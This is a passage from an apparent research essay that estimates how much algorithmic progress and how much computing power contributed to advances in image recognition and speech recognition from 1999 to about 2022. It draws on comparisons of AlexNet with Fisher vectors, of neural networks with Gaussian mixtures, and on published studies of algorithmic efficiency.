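| Convolutional network, medium size | 77.0 | 79.9 |
| Difference | 11.6 | 11.9 |

Augmentation improved both methods by about three points, so the gap between them stayed the same. Chatfield and colleagues also improved the Fisher vectors with more Gaussians, better normalisation and the position of each patch, raising their score to 68.0 from 61.7 in their earlier survey. Adding colour gained about a point, but only without augmentation. Their smallest network, which resembles AlexNet, scored 77.4, nine points above the best Fisher vectors.

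The experiment controls for augmentation and for the final classifier but not for data. Chatfield and colleagues trained the networks on the 1.2 million ImageNet images before using them to describe the PASCAL pictures, while the Fisher vectors had only the 5,011 PASCAL training images. Part of the 11.9 points could therefore come from the additional data. The ImageNet contest fixed the data but let each team choose its own augmentation. The network won by a wide margin in both settings, so neither difference is likely to have been the main cause. A fully controlled comparison would have tested the augmented Fisher vectors in the ImageNet contest, but Chatfield and colleagues gave no ImageNet result for them.

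Computing the features of one PASCAL image with augmentation took about 2.4 seconds for the medium network and about 120 seconds for Fisher vectors, on one core of an ordinary processor. Fisher vectors took less computation to train, however. Training the three networks took between five days and three weeks on a single graphics card.

### Faster chips, bigger datasets and better recipes

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in their introduction that all their experiments suggested their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Some of their figures support this. Training one network with an extra layer on all 15 million ImageNet pictures, then fine-tuning it on the contest set, cut top-5 error from 18.2% to 16.6%. Chatfield and colleagues found that their slowest network, which took about four times as long to train as their fastest,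 had an ImageNet error of 13.1%, compared with 16.7% for the fastest. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, got a significant improvement by increasing the depth to 16 to 19 layers, which also multiplies the computation required.

The 2013 contest is harder to reconcile with the AlexNet paper's suggestion that results could be improved simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, the company Clarifai reached an error of 12.5% with a single network of 65 million parameters, trained for ten days on one Nvidia card. AlexNet had used 10 to 12 card-days for nearly the same number of parameters and had an error of 18.2%. Clarifai's entry doesn't name the card's model, so the card may have been faster, but its founder Matthew Zeiler credited a technique for visualising what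 each layer responds to, which guided his choice of architecture. A Microsoft team experimented with networks of up to about 120 million parameters, and the entry it described as "very large" had an error of 21.7%.

Other teams had trouble matching AlexNet even when they used its design. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Orange Labs trained a network with the same five convolutional and three fully connected layers for a week on one graphics card, and its error was 25.2%. Berkeley's reconstruction of AlexNet had an error of 19.2%. The six-point difference between networks with such similar designs suggests that much of the progress came from know-how about training. This know-how is part of the algorithms, but an ablation of named components would not measure it.

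The older methods also improved. The best 2013 entry without a neural network, from the National University of Singapore, had an error of 22.4%, nearly four points below the 2012 runner-up. Over the same year, the networks improved from 16.4% to 11.7%. Fisher vectors could still be improved after 2012, but another year of work did not bring them close to AlexNet.

### How much of the lead depended on compute

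The published figures allow a rough estimate of how AlexNet would have done with less hardware. The contest entry used five networks, each trained for five to six days on two cards, or 50 to 60 card-days. Using one network instead of five raises top-5 error by 1.8 percentage points, and training it on one card with half the kernels adds another 1.2. If the losses add up, about a tenth of the card time would have given an error near 19.4%, still almost seven points better than the runner-up. The comparison can't show what would have happened with a hundredth or a ten-thousandth of the compute, which is closer to the situation of researchers in the 1990s.

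AlexNet's compute-equivalent gain over Fisher vectors is the factor by which their training compute would have had to rise to match its results. If the error of Fisher vectors follows a scaling law in their length, and training cost is proportional to length, the two Xerox and INRIA entries from 2012 imply a factor of about 450, starting from the runner-up's error. The two results on the 2010 images imply about 30 billion. This range is too wide to put a number on AlexNet's algorithmic advantage, but even a 450-fold increase would have required vectors with hundreds of millions of entries, when vectors with half a million were already hard to store.

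These comparisons count against one form of the claim that computing power was sufficient. Researchers who used the best feature-based methods with the machines and images of 2012 finished ten points behind AlexNet. Supporters of the compute-bottleneck thesis can reply that the right older method to test is the convolutional network, which dates from 1989, rather than Fisher vectors. No entrant tried an unmodified network of that age on the new hardware. The contest therefore shows that the method mattered for a given set of images, but it cannot separate the effect of the method from that of computing power, because AlexNet's design was of little use without fast graphics cards, and rival teams could buy the same cards but had no method that could make good use of them.

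## Direct comparisons in speech recognition, 1999 to 2017

Neural networks had competed with Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition since about 1990, so researchers had already recorded how older networks performed on the computers of the time. A laboratory could also replace only the acoustic model with a network and keep the same recordings, pronunciation dictionary and language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is. This makes speech a cleaner test than ImageNet, where everything except the images differed between teams.

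### The part that the network replaced

A recogniser cuts a recording into frames, which are about 25 milliseconds long and start about 10 milliseconds apart. It summarises the frequencies in each frame with a short list of numbers. The hidden Markov model treats speech as a path through a series of states. In the simplest systems, each speech sound has its own few states, whatever sounds surround it. Better systems use triphones, which are sounds in the context of their left and right neighbours, because the "t" in "stop" differs from the "t" in "tree". There are too many triphones to model separately, so similar ones share states, which leaves hundreds or thousands of "tied" states.

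For each state $q$, the Gaussian mixture gives the probability density of a frame $x$:

$$p(x \mid q) = \sum_{m} c_{qm}\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_{qm}, \Sigma_{qm})$$

where $c_{qm}$ is the weight of the $m$-th bell curve, and $\mu_{qm}$ and $\Sigma_{qm}$ are its mean and spread. The recogniser then searches for the words that best explain all the frames.

Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan were among the first to put a neural network in the mixture's place, in a design called the hybrid. The network does the reverse of the mixture. It takes in several neighbouring frames and outputs the probability of each state, $P(q \mid x)$. Bayes' rule turns this into what the hidden Markov model needs:

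$$\frac{p(x \mid q)}{p(x)} = \frac{P(q \mid x)}{P(q)}$$

Since $p(x)$ is the same for every state, it doesn't affect the search. The program divides each output by how often that state occurs and leaves the rest of the recogniser unchanged. The training labels usually come from an existing Gaussian system, which assigns a state to every frame of the transcribed recordings, so even the deep networks of 2012 depended on the method they were replacing.

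Slow computers may have helped Gaussian mixtures become the standard method. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton argue in *Acoustic Modeling using Deep Belief Networks* that Gaussian mixtures, hidden Markov models and the standard frame descriptions developed together when computers were too slow for more demanding methods. They also explain why mixtures are inefficient. If one frequency band can show $N$ patterns and another can independently show $M$, a mixture needs $N \times M$ components to cover the combinations, while a model that allows several causes at once needs only $N + M$.

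### Larger networks in the late 1990s

Researchers at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley tested how much the hybrid improved as they made it bigger. In *Size matters* (1999), Ellis and Morgan trained networks to recognise television and radio news. They kept the design constant, with one hidden layer, nine frames of input and 54 phonetic categories as outputs, and varied the number of hidden units and the amount of speech. *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes a grid of four network sizes, from 500 to 4,000 hidden units, and four training sets, from about 9 to 74 hours. Results improved over the whole range when the network and the training set grew together.

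Ellis and Morgan found that when training time was limited, about 25 training frames per network weight worked best. More speech was therefore of limited use without the computing power to train a larger network. They also saw diminishing returns for their largest systems.

The training times come from the slides of Ellis (1998), *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort*. The last column shows the error when the network was combined with a recurrent network, which also takes its earlier output as input.

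| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Training time | Word error rate alone | Word error rate combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

The 8,000-unit network had about 2.5 million weights. Robinson and colleagues trained it on special-purpose hardware and counted about $10^{15}$ parameter updates. It also had better training labels than the smaller networks, so the last row overstates what size and data contributed.

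This growth did not make the hybrid competitive. In the 1998 evaluation run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the consortium's system had an error of 21.7% on the first test set, while the best entry, from the French laboratory LIMSI, had 13.8%. From the first row of the table to the last, training compute rose about fifteenfold, while the error fell by 18% for the network alone and 12% for the combination. Matching LIMSI by growth alone would have required about 500 times as much compute at the faster of these rates and 18,000 times at the slower, along with more speech. The estimate is crude, partly because the leading teams also adapted their systems to each speaker, but it suggests that a few years of faster chips would not have closed the gap.

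### TIMIT and pretraining

The revival began with TIMIT, which is small enough for researchers to try many variations. Mohamed and colleagues added a pretraining step, in which they trained the network without labels, one layer at a time, to model the sound itself. They then adjusted it with ordinary backpropagation.

Hinton and colleagues compare the error rates of different methods on the same 192 test sentences. A standard triphone system with Gaussian mixtures had an error of 25.6%. A six-layer network that started from random weights had 23.4%, and one with pretraining had 22.4%. Using eight layers and a less processed description of the sound lowered the error to 20.7%. This description had always been available, but Gaussian mixtures couldn't easily use it because its numbers are strongly correlated.

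However, a Gaussian system trained with the best techniques from large-vocabulary recognition reached a 21.7% error rate at about the same time, better than the pretrained network on standard inputs. On TIMIT, deep networks were competitive, but the margin was small.

### Changing one thing at a time on 24 hours of speech

The clearest breakdown comes from Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*. They trained both Gaussian systems and neural networks on 24 hours of spoken queries to Microsoft's mobile search service. Queries averaged about two words, so they measured the share of whole queries each system got right. The best Gaussian system scored 65.5% on the development set, which they used to compare designs. The networks scored as follows.

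| Network | Queries right |
| --- | --- |
| One layer of 1,500 units, one set of states per sound | 55.5% |
| The same, with training labels from a triphone system | 59.1% |
| 2,000 units | 59.3% |
| Tied triphone states as outputs | 68.1% |
| Three layers | 69.6% |
| Five layers | 70.3% |
| Better training labels and tuned transition probabilities | 71.7% |

Switching to tied triphone states improved the result by 8.8 points, more than all the later steps combined. It moved the network from six points behind the Gaussian system to almost three points ahead. The network still had a single hidden layer, and pretraining made little difference at that depth. With two layers, pretraining improved the result by 1.4 points.

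Dahl and colleagues also checked whether the deep networks did better only because they were bigger. They trained a network with a single layer of 16,000 units, which had slightly more weights than the five-layer network. It scored 68.6%, half a point better than a single layer of 2,000 units and 1.7 points worse than the five-layer network.

On the test set, their best network scored 69.6% against 63.8% for the Gaussian system. Training took about four days on one Nvidia Tesla C1060, a graphics processor with 240 cores. They estimated that it would have taken about three months on the workstation's ordinary processor, since the graphics processor was about 30 times as fast.

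Hinton and colleagues summarise later work on the same task, in which increasing the labelled speech from 24 to 48 hours raised accuracy from 69.6% to 71.7%. Using the additional speech only for pretraining, without its labels, raised accuracy to just 69.8%.

### Switchboard: from 27.4% to 18.5%

Seide and colleagues applied the same method to Switchboard, a much larger collection of telephone calls. They trained their network and their Gaussian baseline on the same 309 hours of speech and used the same language model with both, so differences in data or language model cannot explain the fall in word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. Hinton and colleagues report the intermediate steps between these two rates.

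| Acoustic model | Weights (millions) | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian mixtures | 29.4 | 27.4% |
| Network with one layer, seeing one frame | 43.6 | 29.4% |
| The same, with five more frames on each side | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Seven layers | 45.1 | 19.6% |
| Frames relabelled using the network | 45.1 | 18.6% |
| Smallest weights removed | 15.2 | 18.5% |

All the networks had 9,304 tied triphone states as outputs, so finer targets don't explain the differences in the table. Using neighbouring frames improved the result by 3.7 points. Depth improved it by another 6.1, although that row also includes pretraining, which contributed less than one point on this task. The one-layer and seven-layer networks have the same number of weights, so a pass through the data takes about the same amount of compute for both. The gain from depth is therefore algorithmic and did not require more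 compute, although both networks were far larger than any from the 1990s.

Deeper networks made about a quarter fewer errors than shallower ones of the same size on Switchboard, but only about a twentieth fewer on the 24 hours of search queries. This may be because Switchboard has thirteen times as much training speech, but conversation is also a harder task than short queries.

### When the mixtures had more data

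In some of the comparisons that Hinton and colleagues collected, the Gaussian system was trained on more speech. The figures are word error rates, except those for Bing, which are the share of queries the system got wrong.

| Task | Hours for the network | Network | Gaussian, same data | Gaussian, more data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switchboard, 2003 test | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
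| Switchboard, 2000 test | 309 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 12.3% | | 16.0% (far more) |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | |

On Switchboard, the network matched or beat a Gaussian system trained on more than six times as much speech. The Gaussian system also adapted to each speaker and made several passes over the audio, while the network made one. More training data therefore can't explain the network's success in these tests. More data helped the Gaussian method a great deal, though some of the fall in its error rate from 27.4% to 18.6% came from the adaptation and extra passes.

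The network's advantage was smallest on broadcast news, where IBM's researchers gave both systems inputs already adapted to the speaker. The Switchboard baseline lacked this adaptation, so the 33% cut in errors there probably overstates the network's advantage over the best Gaussian systems. IBM's researchers also used a network to produce inputs for a Gaussian system. This lowered the error by 1.3 points with 50 hours of speech but by only 0.5 points with 430 hours, so the gain on this task shrank with more data.

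Hinton and colleagues concluded that most of the gain came from using neighbouring frames and from predicting tied states. Pretraining had revived interest in neural networks, but carefully chosen random starting weights saved much of the same training time. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* cites several benchmarks on which networks without pretraining matched the best results. It describes the modern systems as quite similar to the early hybrids, but with more computing power, more speech data and better ways of fitting the weights.

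### More speech and larger networks after 2012

The same work also tested network size directly, on Switchboard and a larger combined corpus, with networks of up to ten times the usual number of weights. Examining such networks thoroughly required the larger corpus, much as Ellis and Morgan had needed more speech for their 8,000 units.

By 2015 researchers were changing network design, data and computing power at once. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes a recogniser that replaces most of the separate modules with one network. The English version learned from 11,940 hours of speech, about 84 times as much as the largest Berkeley network of 1998, and the Mandarin version from 9,400 hours. The English version's error rate was up to 43% lower than the group's previous system achieved. The group attributes its results to the network's design, large labelled datasets and computing power together,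 so the 43% can't be assigned to any one of them. The comparisons of 2011 and 2012 are more useful for dividing the credit because less changed between the systems compared.

### Which of these gains needed graphics processors

The table counts one update per weight per frame in each pass through the data, and its last column shows how long that many updates would have taken at the speed of the 1998 Berkeley run. The figures for the later networks are calculated from their published designs. The two Bing rows assume 100 frames a second and leave out pretraining.

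| Training run | Weights | Updates | Time at 1998 speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berkeley, 1998, one layer | 2.5 million | $10^{15}$ | 21 days |
| Bing, one layer, tied states | 2.4 million | $2.5 \times 10^{14}$ | 5 days |
| Bing, five layers | 19 million | $4 \times 10^{15}$ | 12 weeks |
| Switchboard, a single pass, seven layers | 45 million | $5 \times 10^{15}$ | 15 weeks |

The one-layer network that beat the Gaussian system on the Bing queries was no larger than the Berkeley network and would have taken about a quarter as much computation to train. Researchers had enough computing power to train it in 1998. Gaussian systems already used tied triphone states, but researchers didn't combine them with such a network, although Robinson and colleagues had tried different numbers of states and found that their networks worked best with few. Dahl and colleagues found the opposite a decade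 later, using labels from a better system.

Computing power could still have influenced that choice. Giving the 8,000-unit network 761 tied states would have roughly tripled its weights, and giving it the 9,304 states of the Switchboard system would have multiplied them by about thirty. At that size, a three-week run would have taken almost two years. Finer targets were an algorithmic improvement that required more computation as the task became more ambitious. Google's researchers had the same problem on YouTube, where 17,552 states forced them to make the hidden layers smaller.

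The deep networks are a stronger case for the thesis that computing power was the bottleneck. Training the Bing network would have taken 12 weeks, which was possible but allowed only about four attempts a year, and Dahl and colleagues needed many runs to learn which choices mattered. One pass through the Switchboard data would have taken 15 weeks, and training normally requires several passes. Few laboratories had special hardware, and a network of 45 million weights might not have fitted in its memory. The claim that computing power was necessary therefore holds well for the large systems that persuaded the industry, but poorly for the first win over Gaussian mixtures on a small dataset.

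Computing power alone was not sufficient in the Bing experiment. Dahl and colleagues used their graphics processor to run something close to a 1990s hybrid, with one hidden layer and one set of states per sound. It got 59.3% of queries right, while the Gaussian system trained on the same speech got 65.5%. Adding layers helped, but at both one and three layers, networks with these older targets did far worse than networks with tied states. A much larger network of the old kind, trained on far more speech, might have done better, but nobody in these studies trained one.

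## Estimates from published image classifiers since 2012

Researchers have measured algorithmic progress since AlexNet in two ways. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained published designs and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula to published results without training any models.

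### Retraining newer networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI borrowed their method from classic computer science, where people judge a sorting program by how much work it needs for a fixed task. Their fixed task was a top-5 accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet, the score of the AlexNet they retrained. The original single network scored 81.8%, partly because its developers averaged predictions over ten crops of each test image, while Hernandez and Brown used one.

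They took most of the code from public repositories and kept the suggested settings. They trained each network for 90 epochs, or passes through the 1.28 million training images, and noted when its accuracy first reached AlexNet's. The compute for that run is

$$\text{epochs to target} \times \text{operations per image} \times \text{images per epoch}$$

Sixteen networks went into the comparison. The table lists AlexNet and the five that set a new efficiency record.

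| Network | Year | Epochs to target | Billion operations per image | Compute saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would have made each operation 11 times cheaper. Better algorithms therefore did more than cheaper chips to cut the cost of reaching that accuracy. This doesn't show that algorithms mattered more than compute overall, because developers also spent far more on chips.

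The savings came from fewer epochs and fewer operations per image, in proportions that varied between models. GoogLeNet used more than twice as many operations per image as AlexNet but needed so many fewer epochs that its total training computation was lower. On a logarithmic scale, fewer epochs accounted for about half of ShuffleNet v2's saving and about four fifths of EfficientNet's.

Most of the newer networks were less impressive by this measure. ResNet-50, a 2015 design that became a standard baseline, needed only 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the target. VGG-11, a small member of Simonyan and Zisserman's family of very deep networks, needed 38% more compute than AlexNet. It was less efficient than AlexNet at every level of accuracy AlexNet could reach, but it kept improving beyond that level, which a fixed target doesn't measure.

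Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold saving to five ideas. Sparse connections link each unit to only some of the previous layer's outputs. Batch normalisation rescales the signals between layers, and residual connections let a signal skip layers. The other two are searching automatically for good designs and choosing a network of the right size for the task. Sizing alone could matter a good deal, since shrinking a ResNet-50 to suit the easier target reduced the computation by a factor of 2.1.

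Hernandez and Brown tried some ablations but relied mainly on less direct evidence, such as what each network's developers believed had helped. They tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, but it did not learn at all. Batch normalisation had cut compute 14-fold in its inventors' tests, yet Hernandez and Brown could attribute only a 5.8-fold saving to it and residual connections together. Gains measured on one network evidently can't simply be multiplied to estimate the gains on another.

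### How much the 44-fold figure depends on the set-up

Hernandez and Brown counted all 90 epochs of AlexNet's training, but counted the newer networks' training only until they matched AlexNet's final accuracy. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy by epoch 62, and the last 28 epochs added only 0.3 points. If its training had stopped at epoch 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold saving instead of a 44-fold one, which would lengthen the halving time by only about two months.

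The learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the weights, had a larger effect. Researchers usually cut it tenfold every 30 epochs. Many of the newer networks first reached AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown then lowered the rate smoothly for every network except AlexNet, which kept its original schedule. The change often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four and did not meaningfully change final accuracy.

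A smoother schedule counts as an algorithmic improvement, but it needs no new architecture, and someone could have tried it on AlexNet in 2012. Part of ShuffleNet's 25-fold saving therefore comes from training the newer networks in a way that suits an early target, and nobody ran the same test on AlexNet. For the EfficientNet result, one of the network's developers also shortened the warm-up phase from five epochs to one.

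Hernandez and Brown think their figure is, on balance, too low. Only AlexNet had been tuned for AlexNet's level of accuracy, and the copy they retrained probably started from better initial weights than the original. They also left out savings from lower-precision arithmetic and from software that keeps chips busier.

Counting only the final training run, however, overstates the efficiency gain. EfficientNet's basic layout came from an automated search that trained many candidate networks, and the 44-fold figure excludes that compute.

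### Translation, Go and Dota

The method works for any task on which a newer system matched an older one. Hernandez and Brown found faster progress on other tasks, though over shorter periods.

| Task | Older and newer system | Compute saved | Period | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
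| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

The translation figures come from published compute estimates, not from retraining. Training Seq2Seq, a recurrent network, took $4.0 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Training the base version of the Transformer took $3.3 \times 10^{18}$, and it matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through its run. It therefore reduced the compute needed by a factor of $4.0 \times 10^{19} / (0.2 \times 3.3 \times 10^{18})$, or about 61.

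The game results are weaker evidence because in each case one laboratory improved its own system, and first versions are often wasteful. OpenAI trained its system for the video game Dota 2 over ten months while the game's makers kept changing the rules, so some of the original computing went into adapting to those changes. A second run on the final rules was bound to need less.

Hernandez and Brown also chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and shown clear progress, so their rates are weak evidence about problems on which researchers made no progress.

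### Effective compute and the 7.5-million-fold estimate

When researchers use more operations and each operation accomplishes more, the two gains multiply. Hernandez and Brown used this to estimate the growth in effective compute between 2012 and 2018. They took the growth in training compute from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. They multiplied this by ShuffleNet's 25-fold efficiency gain, since EfficientNet came out after 2018, and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold.

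Moore's law explains very little of this increase. Doubling every two years for six years gives a factor of eight. OpenAI's post gives seven, and an earlier version, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave 12 by assuming a doubling every 18 months. The remaining factor of nearly 40,000 came from higher spending, running more chips in parallel and for longer, and moving to chips better suited to neural networks. The shares below are calculated from the logarithms of the factors.

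| Source of growth, 2012 to 2018 | Factor | Orders of magnitude | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore's law | 8 | 0.9 | 13% |
| Spending, parallel running and other hardware gains | 37,500 | 4.6 | 67% |
| Algorithms | 25 | 1.4 | 20% |
| Product | 7.5 million | 6.9 | 100% |

Algorithms also improved faster than Moore's law in this calculation, but spending grew faster than either. A forecast that extrapolated chip prices would have predicted about an eighth of the growth.

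Hernandez and Brown call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, and the two factors are not well matched. The 300,000-fold growth in training runs covers a move from image recognition to Go, while the 25-fold saving comes from image recognition alone. That saving was also measured on very small runs that stopped at AlexNet's accuracy, and multiplying the two factors assumes it holds for runs 300,000 times larger. Hernandez and Brown think 25 is probably too low for the largest systems, because progress was faster in translation and games.

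Their final definition is based on a hypothetical team that scales up 2012 designs until they match the systems of 2018, with more parameters, more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that". They had first wanted to ask what an elite team of 2012 could have achieved with a huge budget, the question the compute-bottleneck thesis raises, but dropped it because nobody can observe the answer. Their final definition still assumes that the hypothetical team could find enough data.

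### A formula fitted to 124 networks

Erdil and Besiroglu studied 124 image classifiers tested on ImageNet, extending a dataset that an earlier group assembled. They mostly estimated training compute from each network's design and the number of training images and epochs, and included at most three of the best networks from any paper.

Their formula treats accuracy as a product of two fractions. The first says how far the network has overcome its shortage of compute, and the second how far it has overcome its shortage of data. Either shortage can therefore hold accuracy down however generous the other input is. With $P$ for top-1 accuracy and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1,

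$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D)$$

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}(t - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln\frac{\text{compute}}{4.7 \times 10^{17}}$$

$$D = \beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}}(t - 2012) + \beta_{\text{data}} \ln\frac{\text{images}}{1.28 \times 10^{6}}$$

Here $t$ is the year of publication, and the two constants in the denominators are the compute and the number of images that AlexNet used. Random noise enters on the log-odds scale. Algorithmic progress appears only through the year, with $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ making each operation count for more and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ making each image count for more.

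| Coefficient | Estimate | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\alpha_1$ | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| $\alpha_{\text{compute}}$ | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| $\beta_1$ | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| $\beta_{\text{year}}$ | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| $\beta_{\text{data}}$ | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

For AlexNet, the year and logarithm terms are zero, so the formula gives $\sigma(0.889) \times \sigma(1.783) = 0.709 \times 0.856$, or 61%. AlexNet's actual top-1 accuracy was about 63%.

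When both shortages are small, the formula reduces to a scaling law in which the error is roughly the sum of two terms, one proportional to compute$^{-0.154}$ and the other to data$^{-0.063}$. Ten times the compute would cut the first term by 30%, and ten times the data would cut the second by 14%.

Erdil and Besiroglu had little data for estimating six coefficients, so they added priors, which are assumptions about likely values made before looking at the data. All the priors were bell curves centred on zero, with a variance of 1 for the two constants and 0.09 for the other four coefficients. They chose these variances by testing how well the formula predicted networks left out of the fit. Without priors, about 5% of the fits to randomly resampled data gave unrealistic values for the effect of training data, so the small share they assign to training data is the least certain of their results.

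### The halving time and the shares

One year of algorithmic progress raises $C$ by as much as multiplying compute by $e^{0.159/0.154}$, or 2.8. The time in which algorithms halve the compute requirement is

$$T_{1/2} = \ln 2 \times \frac{\alpha_{\text{compute}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}}}$$

which comes to eight months with these estimates. Averaging over the resampled datasets gave Erdil and Besiroglu nine months, with an interval from 4 to 25. In Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the same work, they note that this interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

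They then used Shapley values to divide the predicted improvement between pairs of well-known networks.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
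| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101 were trained on the same 1.28 million images as AlexNet. BiT-L and the two ViTs, which apply the Transformer design to images, were trained on much larger collections, so the estimates attribute gains to data only from these models onward.

The original table contains a mistake in the column showing the reduction in error between each pair of models. It lists 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 13.8 from ResNet-50 to ViT-e, but only 27.6 from AlexNet to ViT-e. The first figure should be about 13.8. This looks like a slip in the table and does not necessarily affect the shares.

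For example, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates that training ViT-H/14 took $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about 8,500 times as many as AlexNet. The formula predicts 61% accuracy for AlexNet. Adding only the extra compute raises the prediction to 78%, and adding only eight years of better use of compute raises it to 77%. Adding both raises it to 83%, and the rest of the gain comes from the data side of the formula. Each factor adds 16 or 17 points if it is added first and about six if it is added second, so a Shapley average over the two orders gives them nearly equal credit.

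These shares are very uncertain because the interval around the halving time is wide. Compute doubled about 13 times between AlexNet and ViT-H/14. If algorithms halved the compute requirement every nine months, their contribution was equivalent to another 10.7 doublings, or 45% of the total. The share would be 23% with a halving time of 25 months and 65% with one of four months.

### Why the share of algorithms falls over time

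The formula assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so the shares in the table would not show a slowdown or a burst of invention. The falling share therefore does not mean that researchers ran out of ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu considered estimating a separate rate for each year but had too few networks, most of them from the later years. They warn against reading their result as evidence that the pace was constant.

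The split of credit varies with growth in compute and data. A year of algorithmic progress is worth a factor of 2.8 in compute, so algorithms and compute receive equal credit when compute budgets grow 2.8-fold a year. When budgets grow more slowly, algorithms receive more of the credit, as between AlexNet and ResNet-50. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, budgets grew about 3.1-fold a year, and compute received slightly more credit than algorithms. Larger image collections also received some of the credit. The later shares mainly reflect that companies began to spend heavily on training.

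The rounded summary of 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data comes from a period in which compute budgets happened to grow about as fast as algorithms improved. If budgets had grown faster or slower, the split would have been different even if algorithms had improved at the same rate.

### What it costs in compute to halve the error

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, asked how much extra compute the field needed for each reduction in error. They first released the work in 2020 and revised it in 2022. From more than 1,500 papers across several tasks they found 80 ImageNet networks with usable operation counts, and fitted

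$$\log_{10}(\text{top-1 error}) = a - 0.082\,\log_{10}(\text{compute})$$

Compute grows as roughly the 12th power of performance, defined as one divided by the error. Halving the error therefore takes more than 5,000 times as much compute, with an interval from 1,500 to 17,500. Compute alone explains 71% of the variation in the logarithm of the error. Fitting only the most efficient tenth of networks gave almost the same exponent.

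Thompson and colleagues then added the year of publication as a stand-in for better algorithms. The share of variation explained rose to 82%, and the coefficient on compute shrank from 0.082 to 0.065, so about a fifth of the effect attributed to compute in the first fit was due to the passage of time. In the second fit, three years of algorithmic progress improve accuracy as much as a tenfold increase in compute. This implies that the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every 11 months, close to Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of nine. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Erdil and Besiroglu built on Thompson and colleagues' collection of networks.

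The second fit is additive in the logarithm of the error, so the shares don't depend on the order in which the factors are counted. From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, compute lowers $\log_{10}$ of the error by $0.065 \times 3.9 = 0.26$, and eight years lower it by $8 \times 0.022 = 0.18$. Counting the reduction over time as algorithmic progress gives algorithms 41% and compute 59%. The formula has no separate term for data, and since larger datasets bring larger training runs, part of data's contribution probably counts as compute here. Erdil and Besiroglu's 44% for compute and 12% for data add up to 56%, close to the 59% here.

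When the fit includes the year, halving the error by increasing compute alone takes about 46,000 times as much. Scaling up older designs would therefore have reduced error very slowly, and researchers got as far as they did because designs improved as compute grew.

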